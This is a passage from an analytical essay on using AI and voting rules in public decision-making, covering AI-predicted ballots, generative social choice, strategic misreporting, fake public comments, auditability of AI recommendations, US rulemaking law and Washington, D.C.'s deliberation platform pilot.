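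The AI voters' winning projects matched the humans' much better than their ballots did. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, the winners matched by 69.9% on average, which was 31.6% higher than under greedy selection. Part of that advantage comes from equal shares selecting more winners, since picking 17 of 33 projects at random gives a higher match than picking seven. When Majumdar and colleagues counted only as many winners under equal shares as under greedy selection, the advantage fell to 22.8%.

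### Why wrong ballots can elect the right projects

Mistakes about individuals can cancel out in the totals. If an AI swaps the ballots of D's three supporters in the earlier nine-voter example with those of three people who approved A, B and C, six of the nine ballots are wrong. Every project still has the same number of votes, so each rule chooses the same winners as before.

Suppose the AI instead predicts that everyone approves A, B and C. Only three ballots are wrong, but D has no votes, so even equal shares can't fund it. A proportional rule can protect a minority only if the minority's views appear on the ballots. The second AI predicts individuals better than the first but produces a worse result, because all its mistakes are in the same direction. Language models often make this kind of mistake, as the digital twins did.

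Majumdar and colleagues attribute the good match between winners mainly to project costs. Under equal shares, a cheap project needs few supporters, so it tends to win regardless of who votes. When they removed 80% of Aarau's voters, 84% of the winners under equal shares stayed the same. This supports equal shares, but it weakens the case for AI ballots just as much, because a city might do just as well by asking a small sample of residents.

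### AI ballots for people likely to abstain

The researchers also tested whether AI ballots could make up for people who don't vote. From survey answers, they identified three types of people likely to abstain: those with little interest in politics, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions. They removed these people's ballots, replaced some of them with AI ballots, and measured how much of the lost match with the original result came back:

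recovery = (match with AI ballots − match without them) / (1 − match without them)

For example, if removing the ballots lowers the match to 80% and the AI ballots raise it to 90%, the recovery is 50%.

In the main test, GPT-3.5 cast ballots for up to 94 of 126 people with little interest in politics. Under the equal shares rule, this recovered up to 50% more of the lost match than doing the same for randomly chosen voters. The advantage was about 40% for people with weak digital skills and 25% for those with low trust. Proportional rules recovered about 7.5% more than greedy selection.

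These percentages correspond to very few projects. On average, the benefit of targeting likely abstainers instead of random voters came from 0.71 of a project under equal shares and 0.47 under greedy selection. AI ballots for likely abstainers mostly restored projects that would have lost without those people's votes, while AI ballots for random voters mostly removed projects that shouldn't have won.

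The biggest problem is that these "abstainers" had all voted. They were among 252 residents who had also completed both surveys, which is more effort than most people make, and people who actually abstain may want different things. The AI also relied on survey answers about the kinds of project each person favours, and removing those answers reduced the match more than removing any other information. A city is unlikely to have such answers from people who ignore both its surveys and its votes.

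Majumdar and colleagues don't recommend replacing voters with AI. They want any such use to be temporary and aimed at bringing people back to the polls, and they exclude people who abstain on purpose. A city couldn't easily tell those people from people who forgot to vote or had no time.

The final version, *Generative AI voting* (February 2026), used models that are now old. The researchers collected the AI ballots in 2023 and between April and August 2025, using GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o Mini, Llama3-8B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. Current models are far more capable and might do better, although a conventional machine-learning program slightly outperformed all six language models, and newer models made little difference in the research on digital twins. The main limit may be that a few survey answers reveal too little about how someone would choose among 33 projects.

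### A proportional set of statements

All these rules choose from a fixed list of options. *Generative social choice* uses a language model to write the options, then applies a proportional rule to them. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) used it in *Generative Social Choice* to summarise a population's opinions in a few statements. These statements can contradict one another, whereas the Habermas Machine looks for one statement that everyone can accept.

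To represent 100 people with five statements, the method works like this:

1. The language model writes a statement that at least 20 people should rate as highly as possible.
2. It predicts how everyone would rate the statement, and the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings leave the pool.
3. It repeats both steps for the people who remain, until there are five statements.

If the model's answers are perfect, the result satisfies a condition called *balanced justified representation*. Each of the k statements represents an equal share of the n people, and no group S has a good reason to complain. A group would have one if it met three conditions for some other statement α and some rating θ:

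- it has at least n/k members
- every member would rate α at θ or higher
- every member rates the statement assigned to them below θ

In a trial from August 2024, included in a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans for their views on abortion. Three of the five resulting statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The last expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A second group of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of these people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

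A much simpler method came close to this result. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the opinions at once and asked for five statements, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings. The more elaborate method did better on proportionality. They checked each set of statements for groups that would have preferred a statement from the other set. The largest such group had five members for the proportional set and nine for the simple one, and a group needs 20 members to have a justified complaint. Both sets therefore passed this test, but a statement that nobody wrote might have attracted a larger group.

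The guarantee depends on the model's predictions, which were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. As a safeguard, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants also vote on statements written by other participants. Officials would accept the AI's set only if these votes revealed no group with a justified complaint. This gives people the final say, but it requires them to come back and vote.

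Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extend the method to a limit on total length, such as 100 words. Their version resembles equal shares, with words in place of money. If nine of ten people hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would give a misleading picture, so the first view should get nine-tenths of the words. They prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. In tests on drug reviews and an online discussion of city improvements, their version did better than four simpler methods.

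An official who reads such a set of statements still has to choose a policy. The set is more useful for learning what people think, but it can leave out a small group. In the region with the power plants, a set of five statements protects groups of at least 100 people, so Eastside is just large enough. With four statements, a group needs at least 125 people to be protected, so the set might include no objection to putting all five plants in Eastside.

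## Manipulation, explanation and responsibility for the recommendation

Hofweber and colleagues offer their system partly as a remedy for regulatory capture, in which industries gain too much influence over their regulators. Those industries would still have the money and motive to influence policy. They could misreport what they want, invent supporters, or lobby whoever picks the aggregation rule.

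### Misreporting

When the five people score the importance of a value as 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, the mean is 3. If the mean is the collective score, the last person can raise it to 4 by reporting 14, or to the 9 he wants by reporting 39. If the collective score is instead the midpoint between the lowest and highest answers, he can raise it to 9 by reporting only 17. The midpoint is the result at p = ∞, which some researchers recommend for protecting people with unusual needs, so the setting meant to help minorities is also the easiest for one person to exploit. A scale capped at 10 limits the damage, because he can then raise the mean only to 3.2 and the midpoint only to 5.5.

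He can't raise the median. Reporting 14 leaves it at 2, and reporting 1 would lower it to 1, further from what he wants. The median is therefore a good defence against manipulation when people care only about how close the collective score is to their own.

Most people care more about the resulting policy than about the score. Suppose the system recommends a tram line whenever the median score for sustainability is at least 3. The two residents who scored it at 2 both own shops on the route and want the tram because it would bring customers. If both report 3 instead, the median rises to 3 and the system recommends the tram.

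Rules that weight votes by harm are even more exposed to manipulation. In the example of the five power plants, the weighted vote was tied at 800 to 800. One Eastside resident who claimed 9 units of extra harm instead of 8 would decide where all five plants go.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

No choice of voting rule entirely removes the problem of misreporting. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a result about rules that always pick a single winner without using chance, where voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins, or some voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

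The Schulze method can also be manipulated. In the earlier example, nine agents ranked three statements about children and social media, and statement A, a ban, won. Three of the nine had ranked B first, C second and A last. If those three pretend to prefer C to B, then C beats each of the other statements by five votes to four and wins, which gives them a result they prefer to A.

The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where voting for the one you prefer is always best. Nor does it apply when preferences follow a known pattern, as in the earlier example of nine residents choosing an arsenic limit, where choosing their median favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. Replacing rankings with scores gets around Arrow's theorem but not this one, because Gibbard's version also covers scores. It shows that the best way to fill in a ballot sometimes depends on what everyone else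 submits.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often misreporting helps, or whether voters could work out which false ranking to submit. The three agents above had to act together and know roughly how the other six would vote. People rarely have that information in a city-wide vote, but a company that supplied agents to thousands of residents might. It would know their rankings and could calculate which false ones would help its clients.

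Openness is harder than Hofweber and colleagues suggest, because the public information that lets people check the result would also help a manipulator. A sensible compromise is to publish the voting rule in advance but keep the ballots secret until voting ends, though a platform that recalculates the winner after every change can't easily do this.

### Fake participants

Using the median stops one person from gaining by exaggeration, but that person can still change the result by adding false participants. If the resident who scored the value at 9 adds four false participants who also score it at 9, the median rises from 2 to 9.

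Something similar happened in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million public comments were fake (Arbel, 2021). According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), a coalition of internet providers and trade groups paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each. The coalition had hired firms to collect comments by offering people prizes such as gift cards, but the firms made up comments and signed them with real consumers' names without asking. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported that another 7.7 million apparently came from one college student in California.

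Even the official comment totals were unreliable until recently. On regulations.gov, where most US agencies collect comments, a person who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a land-management proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The government removed the field for entering this number in September 2026.

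In theory, these inflated numbers shouldn't matter much. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the law on federal rulemaking doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and copies of a comment add no new arguments. A system that aggregates preferences removes this protection because each extra participant adds weight, so on this point the proposal is more vulnerable to capture than the process it would improve.

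A large volume of public comments may already sway elected boards. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality agency considered fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It estimated that the fees would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that more than 20,000 opposing comments arrived through CiviClick, a platform that advertises AI help with writing messages. The agency normally gets fewer than ten comments on an item. Its staff contacted a small sample of the senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed their messages, and three said they knew nothing about them. The board rejected the fees 7 to 5.

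The story doesn't fully support its headline. Nobody has established how the campaign used AI, and five replies can't show what share of the 20,000 messages was false. The consultant behind the campaign said it had informed residents about the cost and made it easy for them to object. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge any penalty on gas appliances, which may have worried board members more than the emails did. Canary Media later reported that the agency's own attempts to verify the letters had been inconclusive.

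The low response rate is the main practical lesson. If a tenth of participants were fake, checking 50 at random would catch at least one about 99.5% of the time, provided everyone answered. An advisory system could avoid relying on replies by leaving out any entry that its supposed author hasn't confirmed. It would also have to match people to an official list, and any such list leaves some people out. Matching residents to water accounts, for example, would exclude tenants whose landlord pays the bill.

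Real participants can cause trouble too. Gudiño-Rosero shows that people can write submissions in ways that steer a deliberation run by language models.

### Three questions about an explanation

Hofweber and colleagues call the system's recommendations "inherently explainable", because each one follows from the stakeholders' preferences, the facts and a stated aggregation method. Whether that is true depends on what someone wants explained. A resident who doubts a recommendation might ask whether the calculation is right, whether the system recorded her views correctly, or why an agent said what it did on her behalf. Showing that the calculation is right doesn't answer the other two questions.

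Here is an audit record for an invented consultation in which a state asked 900 residents about its arsenic limit. Some filled in a form, some talked to an agent, and agents predicted the answers of the rest.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options | 3, 5, 10 or 20 ppb, listed by the health department |
| Participants | 900 residents, each matched to a water account |
| Information shown | Estimated cancers and yearly bills at each limit |
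| Favourite limits from 700 residents | 3 ppb: 190, 5 ppb: 170, 10 ppb: 190, 20 ppb: 150 |
| Favourite limits predicted for the other 200 | 3 ppb: 10, 5 ppb: 30, 10 ppb: 110, 20 ppb: 50 |
| Aggregation rule | Median, set by the legislature beforehand |
| Recommendation | 10 ppb |
| Recommendation without predictions | 5 ppb |
| Software | Archived model version, instructions and settings |
| Decision | The official's name, choice and reasons |

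Anyone can check the calculation. Adding the two rows of answers gives 200, 200, 300 and 200, so the median for all 900 residents is 10 ppb. The record also shows that the median among the 700 residents who answered is 5 ppb, so the agents' guesses about the other 200 doubled the recommended limit. An official who saw only "900 residents, median 10" would not know this.

The residents themselves have to check what the system recorded about them. Suppose resident 417 told her agent that she couldn't afford a higher bill, and the agent recorded the correct limit of 20 ppb but gave the reason as "wants local control of wells". Rerunning the calculation would still give 10 ppb and wouldn't reveal the mistake. The mistake would matter if the federal government offered to pay for treatment, as with the two neighbours who shared a ranking but not a reason.

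Only resident 417 can catch this error, so she needs a private code to find her entry. Publishing everyone's entries in full would make outside checks easier, but neighbours in a small town could probably work out who wrote what. Residents may not look at their entries even if they can, since hardly any Habermolt users ever corrected their agents. An auditor could instead contact a random sample of residents and go through their entries with them.

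An agent's stated reason is the hardest part to check. Suppose the system predicted 20 ppb for resident 802, who never answered, and gave her low income as the reason. An auditor can change only her income, run the prediction many times, and see whether the answer changes. If the agent still predicts 20 ppb at every income, then income didn't drive the prediction, though her address might have. This test needs the exact model that made the original prediction, and if the city rented that model from a company, the company may have withdrawn it. Even if the prediction does change with income, the test shows only that income mattered in this case, and reveals little about how the model works inside.

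A system that only counts submitted rankings avoids this last problem and is close to "inherently explainable". That description fits much less well once language models interview people, guess their answers or argue for them. Someone also has to defend the choice of the median in ordinary language, because no calculation can show that it was the right rule to use.

### Revising rules automatically

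As Hofweber and colleagues say, the system could easily rerun its calculation and notify regulators that an old decision no longer holds. Changing the rule itself would be much harder, because people have already acted on it.

In the invented consultation, 51 of the 900 residents could lower the recommended limit from 10 to 5 ppb by changing their answers from 10 to 5. Ordinary inconsistency in survey answers might produce a shift that large, and so could a change of model. If a newer model predicted 5 ppb for 51 residents for whom the old one had predicted 10, the system would report a change in society's values even though no resident had given a new answer.

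Suppose a town builds a plant that can remove arsenic only down to 10 ppb, and agrees to repay the loan at $30,000 a year for twenty years. If the limit drops to 5 ppb after three years, the town still owes $510,000 and needs a different plant. If the limit returns to 10 ppb two years later, the town will have paid for a second plant it didn't need. Utilities that expect such reversals might put off building anything, leaving residents with arsenic in their water.

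The designers could make notifications harder to trigger. They might require a clear majority for the new limit in two consultations a year apart, and ignore any change that disappears when they run the old software on the new answers. A new study on cancer risk should trigger a review sooner than a small shift in opinion, since people could die during a delay. Reviewers should also consider whether changing the rule is worthwhile given the present situation, including the plants that towns have already built. Reviews are still needed, because the old arsenic limit of 50 ppb stood for nearly sixty years, which was surely worse than an occasional false alarm.

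### What the law requires of a regulator

US law would not let such a system change a rule by itself. The rulemaking section of the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* sets out the steps that agencies normally follow:

1. Publish a notice in the Federal Register that describes the proposal and the legal authority for it.
2. Give interested people an opportunity to submit data, views or arguments in writing.
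3. Consider the relevant material, and include in the final rule a concise statement of its basis and purpose.
4. Publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

The requirement to seek public comment has exceptions, such as for military matters, grants, and cases in which an agency has good cause to find comment impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. An agency's claim that its AI system has already consulted everyone would be a poor reason to find comment unnecessary, because a system that records preferences among four limits has no way to record an error that a chemist finds in the cancer estimates.

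People affected by a rule can also challenge it in court, where judges ask whether the agency's decision was arbitrary. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a case about flavoured e-cigarettes, the Supreme Court restated that an agency changing a policy must show that it knows it is changing position, give good reasons, and consider whether people have seriously relied on the old policy. An automatic notice that a rule no longer holds meets none of these requirements. The town with the half-paid plant is the sort of party whose reliance the agency would have to consider.

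The same case suggests a risk for agencies that promise to consult an AI system. The Food and Drug Administration had told e-cigarette makers that their marketing plans would be "critical" to their applications, but then didn't evaluate them, for efficiency. The Court sided with the agency on the other disputed changes but told a lower court to reconsider whether skipping the plans was a harmless error. An agency that told residents their AI agents' views would be critical, and then ignored those views, could expect a similar lawsuit.

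Agencies have started to use AI for the more modest task of classifying public comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a digest of a Bloomberg report, describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that labels each comment as supporting, opposing or neutral toward a proposal. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment. Former officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with such tools, because agencies must show reasoned decision-making and nobody can generally explain how these models produce their results.

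How serious that risk is should depend on what officials do with the output. Officials who use the labels to decide what to read first can still give their own reasons for the rule, but those who read only the labels may miss a comment in the "oppose" pile that raises a point the agency has to answer. Sorting by sentiment also encourages officials to count comments, which the law doesn't require and which people who submit fake comments exploit.

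The official remains responsible for the rule, whatever the system recommends. If officials had to justify only their rejections, as the proposal suggests, accepting a recommendation would be easier than rejecting it, and an overworked official might approve advice without examining it. US law is already better on this point because it requires an agency to state the basis for a rule whether or not it follows the recommendation. "The system recommended 10 ppb" would be a weak basis. The agency would have to explain why residents' median preference is a good reason for that limit under the law it is carrying out.

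### Who may choose the aggregation rule

Sometimes the legislature has already made part of the choice of aggregation rule. For the soot limits, the Clean Air Act excludes any rule that trades health against money. In the Supreme Court case *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), industry groups argued that a standard meant to protect health should take account of the indirect effects of costly regulation. CRS's *The Supreme Court Upholds EPA Standard-Setting Under the Clean Air Act* explains that the justices found that Congress had expressly allowed economic considerations in other parts of the Act, and concluded that it would have done so here too if it had wanted them considered.

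The White House decides some of what the law leaves open. Its budget office publishes Circular A-4, which tells agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of their rules. In November 2023, after a public comment period, the office replaced the 2003 version. The Center for Progressive Reform, which supported the revision, says it was partly intended to account for who gains and who loses from a rule. The new version began to apply to proposed rules in March 2024. In February 2025, under a new president, the office withdrew it and restored the 2003 version.

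The circular was public, so both changes were visible, which is what Hofweber and colleagues want from an aggregation rule. But the circular was still neither stable nor agreed upon. The episode also shows how automatic revision could go wrong by treating the result of an election as a change in society's values. A system tied to the circular would have started notifying regulators in 2024 that their old decisions no longer held, and in 2025 that the new ones didn't either.

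Letting stakeholders choose the rule, as some researchers propose, gives them a say but requires another rule to combine their choices. Leaving it to the company that builds the system is the worst option, since nobody can vote the company out. The most defensible arrangement is probably for elected legislators to set a rule for a whole class of decisions, such as all drinking-water limits, before anyone has voted on a particular one. This would stop officials from choosing a rule for each decision to get the result they want. Lobbyists would target the legislators instead, but they would find it harder to predict which rule will favour an industry across dozens of future decisions than in one.

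Someone also has to choose the options and the stakeholders, and these choices can matter as much as the aggregation rule. If the health department had left 5 ppb out of the options, no rule could have selected it.

### Washington, D.C.

Governments have little experience with any of this. The best-documented American case is Washington, D.C., which in July 2025 became the first US city to use deliberation.io, a platform from the MIT Governance Lab and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The city's technology office, OCTO, announced the pilot in *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program* (2025) as a way to gather residents' views on AI. The main question was how much the city government should support AI innovation.

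Participants answer the question, read and vote on other people's answers, and respond to follow-up questions, according to StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking*. Software selects which comments to show so that people see a range of views instead of the loudest ones. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists other tools that organisers can add, including a Socratic dialogue with an AI and a program that drafts a policy from the discussion. The platform is much simpler than the system Hofweber and colleagues have in mind, because no agent speaks for an absent resident.

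Participation is anonymous, and the platform doesn't check whether people live in the city. Officials say they also want to hear from commuters. The lack of checks is reasonable for an open discussion with little at stake, but someone could easily add fake participants if the result ever determined how the city spent its money.

Evidence of influence on decisions is harder to find. OCTO's November summary, *AI Public Listening Session* (2025), covers a July event where more than 100 residents joined discussion groups and used the platform. The main finding was that residents want a single, simple way to reach city services. The summary says this "validates" a $4.5 million investment in the city's web portals, which sounds like support for an existing plan. It says the feedback will guide future spending on AI and the portals, but doesn't name any decision that changed because of what residents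 said.

It's also unclear what the AI contributed, because the summary combines comments from the discussion groups with those from the platform. After four months the city was still testing the platform, with no end date set, and was considering using it for local budgets. A budget vote would be a much better test of influence. The city could publish its draft spending plan before residents deliberate, then explain each difference between the draft and the final version.
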